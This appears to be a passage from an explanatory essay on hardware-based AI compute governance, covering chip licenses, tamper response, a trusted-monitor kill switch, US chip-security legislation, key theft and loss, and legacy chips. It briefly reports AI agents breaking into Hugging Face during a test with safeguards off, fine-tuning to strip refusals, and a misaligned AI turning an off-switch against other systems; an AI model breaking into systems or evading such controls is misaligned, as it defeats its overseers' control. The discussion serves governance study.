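The table compares these methods with the requirements for a weak link. It includes suspending a customer's account with a cloud company, which rents out computing over the internet.

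| Method | Passive? | Irreversible? | Sure to fail before the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline license | Partly, since the meter has to keep working | No, a new license restores the chip | No, a chip with a broken meter may run indefinitely |
| Security blocks beside essential circuits | Yes, when tampering breaks both | Yes, for the damaged circuits | Intended, but only on paper |
| Sensors that trigger destruction | No | Yes | Only if the sensors and trigger outlast the attack |
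| Key derived from the enclosure wall | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker has what the key unlocks | Not against a very fast attack |
| Erasing the key to the weights | Depends on what triggers it | Only for someone without a backup | Depends on what triggers it |
| Suspending a cloud account | No, someone has to decide | No | No |

None of these methods would respond if a licensed user fine-tuned a model to remove its refusals, because fine-tuning does not damage the chip or its enclosure. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test also ran on computers OpenAI was entitled to use. Petrie and colleagues propose a partial solution, in which the second processor lets a model run only with particular safeguards in place. This would tie the model's ability to run to its safeguards more directly than a license does. But OpenAI had deliberately switched off its classifiers for that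 test, and would presumably have authorized the model to run without them.

### What existed by late 2026

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. It rated control by cloud companies as immediately deployable, because they can already suspend accounts or limit a customer's chips. A customer can avoid this control by moving to a provider in a less regulated country or by owning the chips.

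The closest existing hardware products protect small cryptographic processors. When *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* appeared in 2025, four devices from IBM and a company called Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a certification standard for such hardware. The paper reports that nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. These products are good evidence that tamper response can work, but they do not have to remove as much heat as an AI chip produces.

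Encryption of models while they are running is more developed. By 2025 Nvidia had released an early version of confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted outside a protected part of the processor, but Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Google's AI chips did not yet have the feature when elsiejang1 compared them with Nvidia's in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

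*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton thesis, takes the opposite approach to an expiring license. It presents a hardware module that disables or slows graphics processors when an outside monitor sends an authenticated trigger. The module has no software interface through which a model could bypass it. But if the monitor broke, the model would keep running unless the absence of a signal also counted as a trigger.

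### Chip-security legislation

American lawmakers have concentrated on finding smuggled chips. The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required exported AI chips to include location verification within 180 days of enactment. It would also have required the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could have led to disabling them remotely.

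In June 2026, Bill Huizenga, the Michigan congressman who introduced the bill, offered a revised version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) no longer mentions that study. It calls for a way to verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, and accepts on-site audits or written attestations from trusted companies. It also states that it does not direct the department to require features that may hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing disables a device outside a permitted area.) The amendment does not prohibit manufacturers from adding such features, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States.

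By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the act changed little in the negotiations and would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A requirement to disable chips therefore looks unlikely.

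In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected even to tracking, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

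Nvidia's later actions support Foster's account. Eastland reports that the company announced it would require firms outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track a processor's location for government audits, but a smuggled chip that reports its location can still run a model.

### False shutdowns

A network failure could keep valid licenses from reaching a hospital or a bank, and a flaw in the security blocks could stop licensed chips from working. Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backups, and expects ordinary chip-testing methods to catch most flaws.

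Longer licenses make an emergency stop slower. If licenses last six days, chips will run for three more days on average after a regulator stops renewing them, and some for the full six. In an earlier design, Petrie lets a chip store several licenses to avoid interruptions, but warns that owners might stockpile them before a shutdown. Regulators could require proof that an owner has used the old licenses before issuing more.

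### Stolen and lost keys

An attacker who steals the regulator's private key can issue unlimited licenses. Destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable all the chips that depend on it. Backups protect against this, but each one is another copy that could be stolen.

Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds. The table shows why the fraction matters. It assumes that each regulator's key has a 1 per cent chance of theft and a 1 per cent chance of permanent loss, and that all these events are independent.

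| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can issue licenses | Chance that nobody can issue them |
|---|---|---|
| The only regulator's | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| All three regulators' | 1 in a million | About 3 in 100 |
| Any two of three | About 3 in 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |

Requiring all three signatures protects best against unauthorized use ("never") but is the least reliable when use is authorized ("always"). Requiring any two of the three improves on a single signature in both respects. The benefit would shrink if the regulators stored their keys with the same software, because one flaw could expose all the keys.

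An attacker might also be an AI system. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how to keep a misaligned AI from using an off-switch against other AI systems. A tamper response that nobody can trigger remotely avoids this danger, but a regulator cannot trigger it remotely in an emergency either.

### Abuse by whoever issues licenses

A government that controls licenses could remotely shut down a rival country's companies or a political opponent's computers. Petrie and colleagues accept that a global system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse". They propose that several major states approve every rule, and that chips always allow some basic uses, such as small clusters or approved models, even without a license.

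These guaranteed uses would limit an issuer's power, but regulators could not reliably correct a mistake in them later, because owners would have little reason to install an update that took permissions away. A model approved as safe might also turn out to be dangerous. The other proposed option is to configure the devices only to verify how people use them, without being able to block any use. That would remove the new means of coercion, but the devices would no longer stop working without authorization.

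### Chips already in use

New hardware takes years to design, and the chips already in data centers have no security blocks. Petrie argued in 2024 that a firmware update could add licensing to existing chips within a year, because Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. Nvidia had already restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021, which was probably harder than licensing because the chip had to recognize the type of work. But owners would have to install the update, and it would not stop someone with the skill to modify the hardware. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), however, licensing will probably require chips hardened at the factory.

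The problem would shrink as more chips are made. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had the feature, older chips would provide about 8 per cent of the total after three years. But they would still provide as much computing power as they do now, and some owners might keep them for that reason.

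Cutting the power can still stop older chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that an operator can unplug a data center, and that outsiders can check by measuring how much electricity it draws. This works on any chip and needs no new hardware. But someone has to decide to do it, anyone with access can plug the chips back in, and it might also shut down unrelated systems in the same building, such as a server that holds a hospital's records.
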